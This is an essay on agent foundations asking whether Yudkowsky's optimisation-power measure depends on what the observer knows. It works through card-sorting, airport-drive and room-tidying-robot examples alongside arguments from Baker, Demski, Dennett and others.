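# Does optimisation power depend on what the observer knows?

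## How optimisation power is measured, and how knowledge seems to shrink it

Optimisation, in the broad sense, means steering events towards outcomes that rank high on some scale of better and worse. A chess player optimises when she works towards a win. Natural selection also optimises, without any plan, when it fills a population with bodies that reproduce well. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of theory that tries to define agents and goals mathematically, want to measure how much optimising a person, a program or a stretch of evolution has done. The best-known proposal is *optimisation power*, a quantity in bits that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

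Optimisation power is measured by how unlikely it is that chance would produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one. The less likely this is, the higher the score. But a probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. Anyone who understands a process well expects it to succeed, so the process seems to optimise less to them than to someone who doesn't understand it, even though both are watching the same process. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, disagree about whether the problem lies in the measure or in how people interpret it, and some think there is no problem.

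### From a ranking to a number

Yudkowsky's measure takes two inputs. One is a preference ordering, meaning a ranking of outcomes from worse to better with no sizes attached to the differences. The other is some way of weighing the space of possible outcomes; if there are finitely many, counting them will do. To score a result, count every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that came about (including that one), divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction:

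optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes, in which the second best occurs. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, and minus the base-2 logarithm of a quarter is 2, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits, and the worst would give 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred.

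The measure uses a logarithm because the raw fractions can be extremely small. In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a Shakespeare play. On the logarithmic scale, a one-in-a-million result is 19.9 bits, according to *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026.

Counting outcomes amounts to treating them all as equally likely, which is rarely sensible and is impossible when there are infinitely many. So the more general version replaces the count with a baseline, a probability distribution over outcomes with which to compare the actual result:

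optimisation power = −log₂ (baseline probability of doing at least as well)

mattmacdermott calls this the default distribution. If the baseline is uniform the two formulas agree. If it isn't, they come apart: should the two best of the eight outcomes already have a baseline probability of one half between them, then reaching the second best earns 1 bit instead of 2. The score always belongs to an outcome together with a baseline, and most of the trouble in what follows is trouble about the baseline.

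The other input, the ordering, doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes therefore earns the same 0.58 bits (on a uniform baseline) whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a shortcoming and tries to fix it with utilities, numerical values that do record these differences. Its score is based on the fraction of expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. But anyone can make this score as low as they like by adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability to the list of outcomes. Nearly all the expected utility then comes from avoiding the catastrophe, and the process gets almost no credit. Alex Altair, who has written several drafts on the theory of optimisation, replied under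 the post that an ordering is enough. He argued that an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but optimisation is just a system's state moving up a ranking. The puzzle about knowledge arises either way, so the ordering will do here.

The measure also takes the ordering as given. Any string of heads and tails from thirty coin flips ranks first under some ordering, and relative to that ordering it counts as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky raises this case, and he asks that a claim about what a mind wants should shorten the description of future events by at least the length of the claim itself.

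Yudkowsky interprets optimisation power as how surprised one would be by so good a result if no optimisation process were present. He concludes that highly optimised results are strong evidence for optimisers. A commenter under the 2008 post objected that this does not always follow, and the objection seems right. Suppose we know in advance that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimiser and without one, and optimisation power measures only the second. The objection does not undermine optimisation power as a measure, but it does show that "surprise" has a definite meaning only relative to a hypothesis.

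### A sorted deck

A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. A program that sorts a shuffled deck produces the one order that counts as best. Under a uniform baseline, the probability of doing as well as the program is 1 in 52!, so its optimisation power is log₂(52!), or about 225.6 bits.

A worse program gets a lower score. Suppose we rank orders by how many cards, counting from the top, are in their right places, and a weak program gets only the top four right. A random shuffle does at least that well once in 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 = 6,497,400 tries, so the program scores 22.6 bits.

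Suppose several people watch the good program, and each uses their own probability that the deck will come out in order. They differ only in how confident they are that the program sorts cards. If it doesn't, they all expect a random order.

| Observer's credence that the program sorts | Improbability of the sorted deck, in bits |
|---|---|
| None at all | 225.6 |
| One in a thousand | 10.0 |
| One half | 1.0 |
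| 99.9% (has read the code, allows for a bug) | 0.0014 |

The program is the same in every row. Even a faint suspicion, one chance in a thousand, removes more than 215 of the 225.6 bits of measured optimisation power, and reading the code removes the rest. So the difficulty arises even for an ordinary person with a hunch, not only for a being who knows everything.

### Baker's objection

Garrett Baker stated the difficulty in a 2023 comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. He was sceptical of any measure that is based on a prior over outcomes and how narrow a target the process hit. To him, such a measure seemed to imply that knowing more about an agent's inner workings makes its outputs objectively less optimised. It also seemed to imply that an optimisation algorithm is no longer one to the person who wrote it, because they know what outcome it will reach. He knew that people had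 fixes for this, but found them ad hoc.

The worry takes two slightly different forms. A spectator who reads the sorting program's code has only learned something. The programmer knows the same facts, but in a sense she also put the order into the deck when she wrote the program. It can seem that the optimising happened then and that each later run merely carries it out. This second form of the worry is partly about who deserves the credit, as well as about knowledge.

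Yudkowsky had come close to both forms in 2008. He observed that humans give little credit to a solution they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard, because their own minds supply it without apparent effort. He also observed that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, had to optimise only once, to build the machine, whereas the machine had to optimise every game separately. He argued that such judgements concern how impressive a solution is to humans, which he thought a more complicated quantity than optimisation power and a poor basis for a theory. This is reasonable, but it works only if optimisation power itself has a baseline that doesn't vary with the observer's cleverness, and Baker doubted that it does.

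The first commenter to reply told Baker that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who asks how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser. Once we grant that there is one, the result is less surprising to us, but the process is no less of an optimiser. Another commenter worried that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". Baker accepted that he would be less surprised, but objected that a definition based on priors doesn't look fundamental. He compared it to defining an atom as whatever part of the world whose replacement by random noise destroys the evidence that an atom is there. He doubted that anybody could build atomic theory on such a test, even if it picked out atoms correctly.

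The defender answered that measuring something is different from defining it. Length measures how much of an object there is, but nobody defines an object as a thing with length. Likewise, optimisation might be the movement of a system's state up an ordering, with Yudkowsky's bits measuring how much of it has occurred. This helps with the definition but less with the measure. As another commenter pointed out, length seems to be a feature of the object, whereas a probability seems to be a feature of someone's beliefs about it. Two people with good rulers will agree on an object's length, but the observers in the table above disagree by 225 bits even though their arithmetic is correct.

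Ulisse Mini raised a similar worry in *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a short post he labelled as random ranting about things that confused him. He asked whether an asteroid optimises, if optimisation means pushing the world into low-probability states. Astronomers can predict its path years ahead, so how improbable was the collision? He then asked the same about Elon Musk. Many of Mini's readers would call Musk a powerful optimiser, yet a sufficiently powerful predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. Mini suspected that the subjectivity of probability spreads to every concept that uses it, so that optimisation may be part of an observer's model of the world and not of the world itself. He also asked whether the Bible performs optimisation, since the world would look different without it, or whether its authors do, which is the same question Baker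 raised about the programmer.

The informed observer's score seems too low for the sorting program, but the asteroid differs from Baker's cases because the ignorant observer's score seems too high. Someone who knows no astronomy would find the impact wildly improbable, so if a crater there happened to suit somebody's preferences, this observer would have to credit the asteroid with a great deal of optimisation. The least informed observer's score is therefore not always the right one to use.

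### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the puzzle goes like this:

1. The optimisation power of a process is the improbability, for an observer, of things turning out at least as well as they did.
2. An observer who knows how the process works gives its result a probability near 1.
3. So for that observer the optimisation power is near 0.
4. But how much a process optimises is a fact about the process, and doesn't vary with who is looking.

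The third step follows from the first two. It contradicts the fourth if the same process scores 225.6 bits for a second, less informed observer.

The argument still works for unreliable optimisers, though they might seem to undermine step (2). A good poker player loses many hands, and no amount of knowledge about her makes tonight's result nearly certain. But suppose an observer correctly forecasts a process, including its noise, and uses that forecast as the baseline. A result in the top quarter of what the process does will occur at most a quarter of the time, and in general a score above *t* bits has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. The average score therefore can't exceed about 1.44 bits, whether the process is a grandmaster's play or a series of random moves. An informed observer who scores processes this way loses nearly all ability to tell strong ones from weak ones, which is arguably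 worse than scoring them all at zero.

Step (1) is where the wording needs care, because "the improbability, for an observer" could refer to any of three distributions:

- The forecast without the process gives the observer's probabilities for what would happen if the process were absent. For the shuffled deck with no program, the probability of perfect order is 1 in 52!.
- The forecast with the process gives the observer's probabilities on the supposition that the process is there and running. For someone who has read the sorting code, the probability of perfect order is about 1.
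- The all-things-considered forecast is what the observer actually expects, given everything they know, including their uncertainty about whether there is a process and what it does.

The all-things-considered forecast is a weighted average of the other two. If the observer gives credence *c* to there being a working sorter, and otherwise expects a random order, their probability for a sorted deck is *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 1/52!. The table of observers uses this formula. Even a tiny *c* greatly reduces the measured optimisation power, because one in a thousand is still vastly more than one in 52!, so *c* makes up almost all of the observer's probability for a sorted deck.

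Read literally, Yudkowsky's text uses the forecast without the process. The puzzle comes from an unstated switch to the all-things-considered forecast, which for a fully informed observer is the same as the forecast with the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses separate distributions to score outcomes and to weight those scores. Its default distribution, which represents our beliefs about the outcome if we don't act (or take some default action), sets the score of each outcome. The distribution induced by an action gives the probability of each outcome if we take that action. The action's optimisation power is the average score, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a sorting program works 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the deck in random order, and only perfect order counts as success. Success scores 225.6 bits and failure scores zero, so the program's optimisation power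 is 0.99 × 225.6, or about 223.3 bits. Knowledge of the program's reliability affects the weights, so learning that it never fails would raise its power slightly.

That largely answers Baker, and a reply to him made much the same point with the example of a room-tidying robot. But the forecast of what would happen without the process still depends on what the observer knows, now about the cards rather than the program. Suppose the deck was already in order before the program ran. An observer who had looked would say it would have been in order without the program, and would score the program at 0 bits, while one who hadn't looked would still score it at 225.6. Now suppose the deck was out of order and the observer had looked. They would be practically certain that an untouched deck would stay that way, and the program's score would rise without any clear limit as their certainty grew.

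Mini's post makes the same problem harder with a parable about imagining that there had been no storm in Texas today. An ancient Greek finds this easy, since Zeus might have been less angry. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days ago says that the weather in the neighbouring states would have had to be different too. A superintelligence can only say that there had to be a storm. If that is right, the better someone understands the world, the less sense they can make of the process being absent, so a baseline built on its absence may be least available to the people who know most. But this isn't obviously right, because we can usually say what would happen to a deck if nobody ran the program, however well we understand why somebody did. If we doubt the answer, we can set up the same deck again and not run the program.

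The responses to the puzzle differ over which step has to give way:

- If optimisation is relative to what an observer can predict, (4) is false, and it is no scandal that a process should optimise for one observer and not for another.
- If the right comparison is with the world without the process, (1) needs amending so that it names that forecast alone, and (3) no longer follows from knowledge of how the process works.
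- If optimisation is convergence from many starting states, (1) is wrong altogether, because what counts is how large a set of starting points leads into a small target and how well the system gets back on course after a disturbance.
- If optimisation is a fall in description length, (1) should replace the observer's probabilities with the length of the shortest program that outputs the state of the system, which is meant to be a fact about the state itself.
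- If optimisation is relative to a stated frame, meaning an explicit choice of things like the system's boundary and the computing budget, then (1) should mention the frame in place of the observer, and (4) holds once the frame is fixed.

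## The view that optimisation is relative to what an observer can predict

The simplest response to the puzzle is to accept its conclusion and give up step (4), the claim that how much a process optimises doesn't depend on who is observing it. On this view, a sorting program could be an optimiser for a stranger but not for its programmer, and neither would be mistaken, just as a key can be hidden from one person and in plain sight of another.

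Yudkowsky went part of the way towards this view in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he asked when it is useful to describe a thing as having wants. He required that the description save more than it takes to state, and that no better description leave optimisation out. A coin that always lands heads fails the second test. We could predict every toss correctly by saying that the coin wants to land heads and always gets its way, but we would do just as well by saying that it always lands heads.

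Yudkowsky called this requirement epistemic rather than physical, since which description is better depends partly on what the person using it can work out. A powerful enough mind might never need to mention a human being's wants, because it could model the regularities of our brains mechanically, which the rest of us can't do. In his view, describing a system as optimising is better than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its steps but can still predict that it will end up in a narrow set of outcomes.

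An observer who suspects that a mind is at work, but doesn't know what it wants, has to use some of the evidence to infer its preferences and some to infer its power. These inferences then have to predict enough of the remaining evidence to justify assuming a mind. Someone who could already predict the steps gains nothing from that assumption, so it can be useful to one observer but not to another.

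### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky is visiting an unfamiliar city, and a local friend drives him to the airport. At each junction he has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, yet he is confident that it will get to the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different. Predicting the Solar System with a precise model requires the planets' starting positions and a simulation forward from them, but he can predict where the drive will end without even knowing where it begins. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

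This kind of belief has content, even though it doesn't predict any of the steps. Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so he would make the same prediction for both in any given position. But because he thinks Kasparov is the better player, he expects the final position to be a win for Kasparov, and this could turn out to be false.

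*Belief in Intelligence* gives no numbers for the drive, but a simplified city shows what changes as an observer learns more. Suppose the drive passes through ten junctions with three exits each, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of turns, 27 of which end at the airport. An observer's uncertainty about the turns is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences that seem equally likely to them. Their surprise at the driver's arrival at the airport is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave it.

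| Observer | Uncertainty about the turns, in bits | Surprise at reaching the airport, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the car is wandering at random | 15.8 | 11.1 |
| Knows the destination but not the city | 15.8 | 0 |
| Knows the destination and the city, but not which route the driver prefers | 4.8 | 0 |
| Knows the exact route | 0 | 0 |

A passenger who knows the destination but not the city can't predict the turns. Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to speak of optimisation in this situation. It is less useful for someone who knows the city, and not useful at all for someone who knows the route. But if all four observers take the wandering car as their baseline, they will all give the drive an optimisation power of 11.1 bits. They differ in how much they gain by thinking of the driver as somebody with a goal.

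A commenter objected that we can say the same of pinball. The ball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and we don't consider gravity intelligent. Another commenter replied that we can prove the ball will reach the bottom from the odds of it bouncing left or right at each point, whereas we couldn't tell from a list of odds for Kasparov's moves that he will win. The claim about Kasparov is true only of odds that a weak player could supply. Correct odds for both players' moves in every position would also determine his chances of winning, which returns us to the case of the observer who can predict everything.

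The more useful objection concerned a thermostat. If we set one to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Yet we know exactly what makes a thermostat turn the heating on. So we can know how a system works and still be unable to predict its steps, because we don't know what will happen to it.

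This partly answers Baker's case of the programmer who knows where her own algorithm will end up. She knows the sorting code but not the order of the next deck, so she can predict that the deck will come out sorted but not which cards the program will move. By Yudkowsky's test, it should still be useful for her to think of the program as aiming at a sorted deck, until somebody shows her the deck and she works through the code by hand.

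### Alice and Bob

In 2022 Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, coined the term "Vingean agency" for the kind of agency an observer sees when they can predict that someone will succeed but not what steps they will take. He named it after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had discussed how hard it is to predict agents cleverer than oneself.

Demski imagines that Bob believes Alice is smarter than him in every way, meaning that she knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob may not share her goals, but he expects her to achieve them at least as well as she would by following the best plan he can think of. He can't predict what she will do. He can narrow down his expectations only by working out what would help or hinder her goals, so he understands her purely as something that pursues them.

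Bob doesn't think Alice is mistaken about anything, so his best estimate of her beliefs is his own beliefs, and he hardly needs to consider hers separately. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude directly that there is probably cheese on the left. This is odd, because we usually model an agent as having beliefs as well as goals.

A commenter proposed a case in which Bob would need to keep Alice's beliefs separate from his own. Bob is a mediocre physicist, and Alice has just invented general relativity. He knows she believes that space and time are relative, but he has no idea what this means, so he has to keep using Newtonian physics to make predictions, even where it contradicts her beliefs. Demski replied that Bob also believes space and time are relative, on Alice's authority, but doesn't know enough to use that belief. He was less sure about a variant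 in which Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't divide into equations. Bob might notice that the letter beta appears often, but this is a fact about Alice's habits that he couldn't have learned by asking what he would do in her place.

At the other end of Demski's spectrum, Alice's behaviour is so simple that Bob can predict it completely. In between, each of them knows things that the other doesn't. Bob can move along the spectrum by learning more about the world or by getting better at working out the consequences of what he already believes. As he does so, Alice's Vingean agency shrinks, even if she doesn't change, and it vanishes once he can predict everything she does.

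Demski doesn't conclude that agency is an illusion, but he objects to theories that start from the far end of the spectrum. The standard arguments for treating agents as maximisers of expected utility, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, begin with all of an agent's choices, including choices it will never face, and then show that suitable beliefs and preferences would account for them. A theorist who starts with all the choices has already predicted everything, so there is no Vingean agency left to study. Demski thinks this may lose an important part of what agents are, which makes sense only to an observer with limits. He suggests that Yudkowsky's optimisation power is arguably one way of making Vingean agency precise.

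He also suggests that agency may just be Vingean agency from some perspective. From his perspective, ants have very little Vingean agency, because he understands how they find the food in his house. But he can easily take a more naive perspective in which they simply find the food, and this is usually the more efficient way to think about them.

On this suggestion, ants are agents because there is *some* perspective from which they have Vingean agency. They therefore remain agents however much any particular person learns, and step (4) is safe again. However, too many things may then qualify as agents. Mini's asteroid doesn't obviously qualify, because someone who knows no astronomy can predict neither the path nor the impact, and Vingean agency requires the observer to get the result right. But the pinball does qualify, because somebody who had only ever noticed where the balls end up could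 predict the result and none of the bounces. So the suggestion needs a further condition to separate the ants from the ball, and that condition would have to concern the ants and the ball themselves, since the two observers are in much the same position.

### Whether the optimiser goes or only the surprise

Altair was the first to answer Baker, arguing that the optimiser is still there even when an observer knows enough not to be surprised by the outcome. He read Yudkowsky's measure as a direct application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, which always needs a prior to start from. Here the starting point is the supposition that there is no optimiser, which an observer can use without believing it.

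An omniscient observer could still ask what would have happened without the process, although Demski has objected that this baseline requires the observer to forget the agent. The retort that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything therefore doesn't apply to Altair's position. It does apply to Vingean agency, where it is true by definition. Anyone who thinks that optimisation is nothing more than Vingean agency has to accept that optimisers exist only for observers with something left to learn.

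Baker wasn't satisfied with the distinction between surprise and optimisation, and he used a comparison with atoms to explain why. We might detect every atom correctly by replacing parts of the world with random noise, but we wouldn't learn what an atom is made of or why it behaves as it does.

The same complaint applies more strongly to the observer-relative view. Even if the passenger does well to think of his friend as heading for the airport, we would still like to know what about the friend makes the prediction come true. The passenger's inability to predict the turns doesn't explain this, since he couldn't predict a lost driver's turns either. Altair's comparison with length partly answers the complaint, because it lets him define optimisation as movement up an ordering, which is at least a fact about the system. But if he is right, step (4) is true of optimisation itself, and what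 varies with the observer is only one way of measuring it.

### Balloons and bubbles

A commenter on Demski's account didn't see why it was a problem that agency vanishes under close inspection, since every abstraction becomes useless once we can compute the level below it perfectly and with little effort. Someone seeing a helium balloon for the first time could use the densities of the gases and Archimedes' principle to predict that it will rise. The principle says that a fluid pushes an object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the object displaces. With enough computing power, they could also add up the forces from individual molecules and find a stronger push on the bottom of the balloon than on the top, but this wouldn't cast doubt on the first method.

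Demski answered that he had a different problem in mind. Expected utility theory is our best-developed account of agency, but it isn't connected to the notions of optimisation it should go with. He suspected that ignoring the observer's uncertainty was one reason for this.

The balloon example makes the observer-relative view seem less strange, since we already use many concepts that a perfect calculator could do without. But it shows only that an observer may not need a concept, not that the concept has nothing to describe. Someone who tracks every molecule has no use for the density of helium, but the helium still has one, and they could calculate it at any time by adding up the mass in a litre. For optimisation to be relative in a way that makes step (4) false, the friend's optimising would have to be absent for the observer who knows the route, not just unnecessary for predicting the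 drive.

One LessWrong commenter does make this stronger claim, holding that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. The commenter's example is boiling water. Bubbles form, grow as they rise, split when they get too big, sometimes merge, and die at the surface, so describing them from the outside sounds a lot like describing bacteria. We still don't see bubbles as agents, and the commenter thinks this is because we understand the physics and can make more bubbles whenever we like. On this view, anything else we understood that well would also stop looking like an agent.

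Someone else offered UCB as a counterexample. UCB is a simple rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, such as a row of slot machines. It always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. This person could understand a machine running UCB down to the physical level and reproduce it at will, yet it still seemed to them to be running an optimisation algorithm. This seems right. Understanding UCB explains how it comes to favour the better options, which is what we wanted to explain, whereas understanding bubbles only removes the false impression that they are trying to do something.

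### Turing and Dennett

Alan Turing held something close to the observer-relative view in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He called the idea of intelligence "emotional" rather than mathematical, and thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our state of mind and training. One person might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. This is nearly the same as Baker's case of the programmer, but Turing didn't treat it as a problem. However, he was writing about what we are inclined to call intelligent, which can vary from person to person even if the facts about the object don't.

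Daniel Dennett worked out the best-known theory of this kind, and Yudkowsky borrowed a term from it. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and abundantly predict from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

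Dennett rejects the view that agency is in the eye of the beholder, though he admits that his earlier presentations sometimes invited that reading. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) draws a similar conclusion from his account, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Dennett finds it intolerable that a creature should be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is a perfectly objective matter. He allows that in some cases, such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, but he says it is still an objective fact that the case is one of these.

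Dennett tests this against an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough physicists could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without ever thinking of us as believing or wanting anything. To them we would be like simple thermostats, and it seems to follow that from their point of view we are not believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he, or somebody else, could have placed the order in indefinitely many other ways with much the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see that, they have missed a pattern in the world.

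Dennett then has a Martian compete with an Earthling. They both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour to get a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including the braking that prevented a collision at a junction five miles away. To a Martian with no idea of beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success would look like magic. The Earthling is in the same position as Yudkowsky on the way to the airport, and the Martian is in the same position as Demski's Bob once Bob can predict everything.

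Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test for whether such a pattern is real. We can always transmit a picture of 900 black and white dots by listing them one by one, which takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. A pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and these patterns would have been there all along. Two people may even bet successfully on different patterns in the same data, one using a simple pattern and allowing for many errors, the other using a complicated pattern with few errors. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of these patterns is real.

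His most relevant example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Nothing is hidden, so anybody who applies this rule patiently can predict the future of any arrangement with certainty. In principle, someone could build a computer out of the shapes that move around the grid and have it play chess against itself. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could guess what the grid will do by working out White's best move, while anyone else would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

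So in the Life world everyone can be Nozick's Martian, and the chess player is still there. But Dennett's test is about the length of a description, and in the Life world the rule and the starting arrangement already describe exactly everything that will ever happen, so mentioning chess doesn't make the description any shorter. It saves a great deal of calculation, which matters only to somebody whose calculation is limited. If the reality of the pattern rests on this saving, a Martian with unlimited computing power could fairly say that it doesn't need the pattern and isn't missing anything. In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett* (1995), the philosopher Pascal Engel argued more generally that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support the realism Dennett wants from it, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level is related to the physical ones.

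Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the comments on jbkjr's post. People who worry about AI often argue that a system with the wrong goal may do something new and disastrous once deployed. If "it has a goal" means only that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, that doesn't explain why the stance should keep working in situations nobody has yet observed. Shah thought the explanation had to come from something else, such as the system's internal workings. jbkjr agreed, but still held that the stance explains what we mean by an agent. This is Baker's complaint about the atoms again, and it has practical consequences here because a record of successful predictions doesn't by itself show how far the success will extend.

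Dennett supports the view that how we find agents, and who needs to look for them, depends on the observer, but he undermines the view that their existence does. The stockbroker example shows this better than the chess player, because it depends on what would have happened if the details had been different, not on calculation being difficult. Likewise, if a road had been closed, Yudkowsky's friend would have taken another one and still reached the airport, whereas a car that merely happened to be rolling that way would not. An observer who could predict each turn of the actual drive might never have considered this, but it is true of the friend regardless, and an observer who really knew everything would know it.

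## The view that the comparison is with the world without the process

Some people think optimisation power was always meant to compare what happens with what would have happened without the process. An observer who can predict every turn of a drive to the airport can still ask where the car would have gone with nobody steering it. If they are right, step (1) of the puzzle should refer to how improbable a result this good would be if the process were absent. An observer can estimate that without believing the process is absent, just as a doctor can estimate how a patient would have fared without the drug she gave him.

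*Measuring Optimization Power* uses the phrase "in the absence of optimization", but does not specify how much we should imagine removing. Suppose a robot tidies a room that its owner would otherwise have tidied herself. Without the robot, the room would still have ended up tidy, but without any optimisers it would have stayed messy. Defenders of the view usually mean that we should remove one process and leave the rest of the world unchanged.

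A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed why we can't simply count outcomes. Suppose the first outcome on our list is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the others are a huge number of ways for them to break. If we rank the first outcome highest and treat them all as equally likely, everything counts as a very strong optimiser. With a billion ways for the laws to break, a stone would score about 30 bits whenever they hold. The commenter concluded that a measure has to account for what would have happened anyway. The stone should then score 0, because the laws would have held without it.

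### The room-tidying robot

Another commenter in the same thread answered Baker with an example. Someone has built a robot that tidies rooms, and wants to measure its optimisation power. The room can be either tidy or untidy. The natural baseline is the builder's beliefs about how the room will end up if she leaves the robot out of it. She is extremely confident that it will then be untidy, and gives this a probability of 2047/2048, which leaves 1/2048 for a tidy room. She puts the robot in, and it tidies the room:

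optimisation power = −log₂ (1/2048) = 11 bits

Now suppose she studies the robot until she is certain that it will succeed. Her probability of a tidy room with the robot rises to 1, but the score depends on the 1/2048 probability of a tidy room without it. Studying the robot doesn't change that probability, so the score is still 11 bits. A neighbour who thinks the robot is a vacuum cleaner will also arrive at 11 bits if he agrees with her about how the room would have ended up without it.

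The score changes when she learns more about the room. If she decides that the chance of it being tidy without the robot is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, the score rises to 20 bits. If she finds out that her flatmate tidies up one day in eight, it drops to 3 bits. The more confident she is that the room would have stayed untidy, the more of an optimiser the robot looks. The commenter's explanation was that bits in information theory measure a reduction in uncertainty, whereas these bits measure a difference between the world and a counterfactual.

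However, facts about a process can also be evidence about what would happen without it. Suppose the builder reads the robot's code and finds that it switches itself on only when a cleaner is due. She has learned that somebody else would have tidied the room on those days, so her score for the robot should fall. The view rules out lowering the score merely because the robot's success has become predictable.

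### Knowing exactly what would have happened

The builder gave a tidy room a small probability, and the commenter remarked in passing that we have to avoid probabilities of 0. Such probabilities can arise when an observer is certain what the outcome would have been without the process. If that outcome is at least as good as the actual result, the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual result is 1, and the optimisation power is 0. If it is worse, the probability is 0 and the optimisation power is infinite.

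For an observer who has looked through the deck of cards and is certain that its order won't change if it is left untouched, the sorting program scores infinity unless the deck was already sorted. The weak program, which gets only the top four cards right, also scores infinity unless those four were already right. The gap of about 200 bits between the two programs therefore disappears.

Averaging the scores doesn't help either. A program that succeeds once in a hundred runs has a 1% chance of an infinite score, so its average score is infinite too, and this observer can't distinguish it from a perfect sorter.

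The usual remedy is to require that no observer ever be completely certain. This keeps the scores finite but doesn't make them very informative. An observer who allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the deck will come out in order by itself gives the good program about 30 bits, while one who allows a one-in-a-trillion chance gives it about 40. Both have seen the cards and understand the program. The ten-bit difference reflects only how sure each observer is that they remember the deck correctly and that nobody will interfere with it.

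### The controlled experiment

One participant in the thread didn't accept the distinction between resolving uncertainty and comparing the world with a counterfactual. If I don't know whether you will say yes or no, there are two possibilities, and when you say yes I gain one bit because you have ruled one out. On this view, learning about the world is the same thing as ruling out counterfactuals. The critic took Baker to be saying that events unfold in only one way. Somebody with all the information would see that the robot cleans the room, and for them "there is no relevant counterfactual". As we learn more, the counterfactual worlds should get closer to the actual one, so optimisation power should shrink too.

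The person replying first answered that the formulas compare the actual world with a fixed baseline. Learning more about the actual world might bring the two closer together or push them further apart, so the score has no general tendency to fall to zero. The critic may instead have meant that a sufficiently well-informed person can't coherently imagine the world being different. That would be an argument against using counterfactuals to define anything, and the person replying wasn't convinced by it. Anyone who is convinced can run a controlled experiment. They set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then set up the room the same way again and record what happens without the robot.

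In this exchange the critic seems to confuse possibilities that are still open to an observer with cases that she knows didn't happen. Before you answer my question, yes and no are both open possibilities for me, and your answer rules one of them out. But the builder always knew that the robot was in the room, and she is asking about the room without it. Learning every fact about how the robot tidied the room wouldn't change that question. The experiment makes this clearer, because the second room is a real room that she can go and look at.

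The experiment is less good at producing the score, because the formula requires a probability and one run with the robot and one without give only two outcomes. To get a figure like 1/2048, the builder has to repeat the run without the robot many times and count how often the room ends up tidy. But if she restores the room exactly and keeps everybody out, it will be untidy every time. The frequency is then zero and the score is infinite, as it was for the observer who had seen the deck. She will get a finite score only if something varies between the runs, such as the kind of mess or whether her flatmate is at home. The experiment therefore makes the baseline independent of what anyone believes, but somebody still has to decide what to vary.

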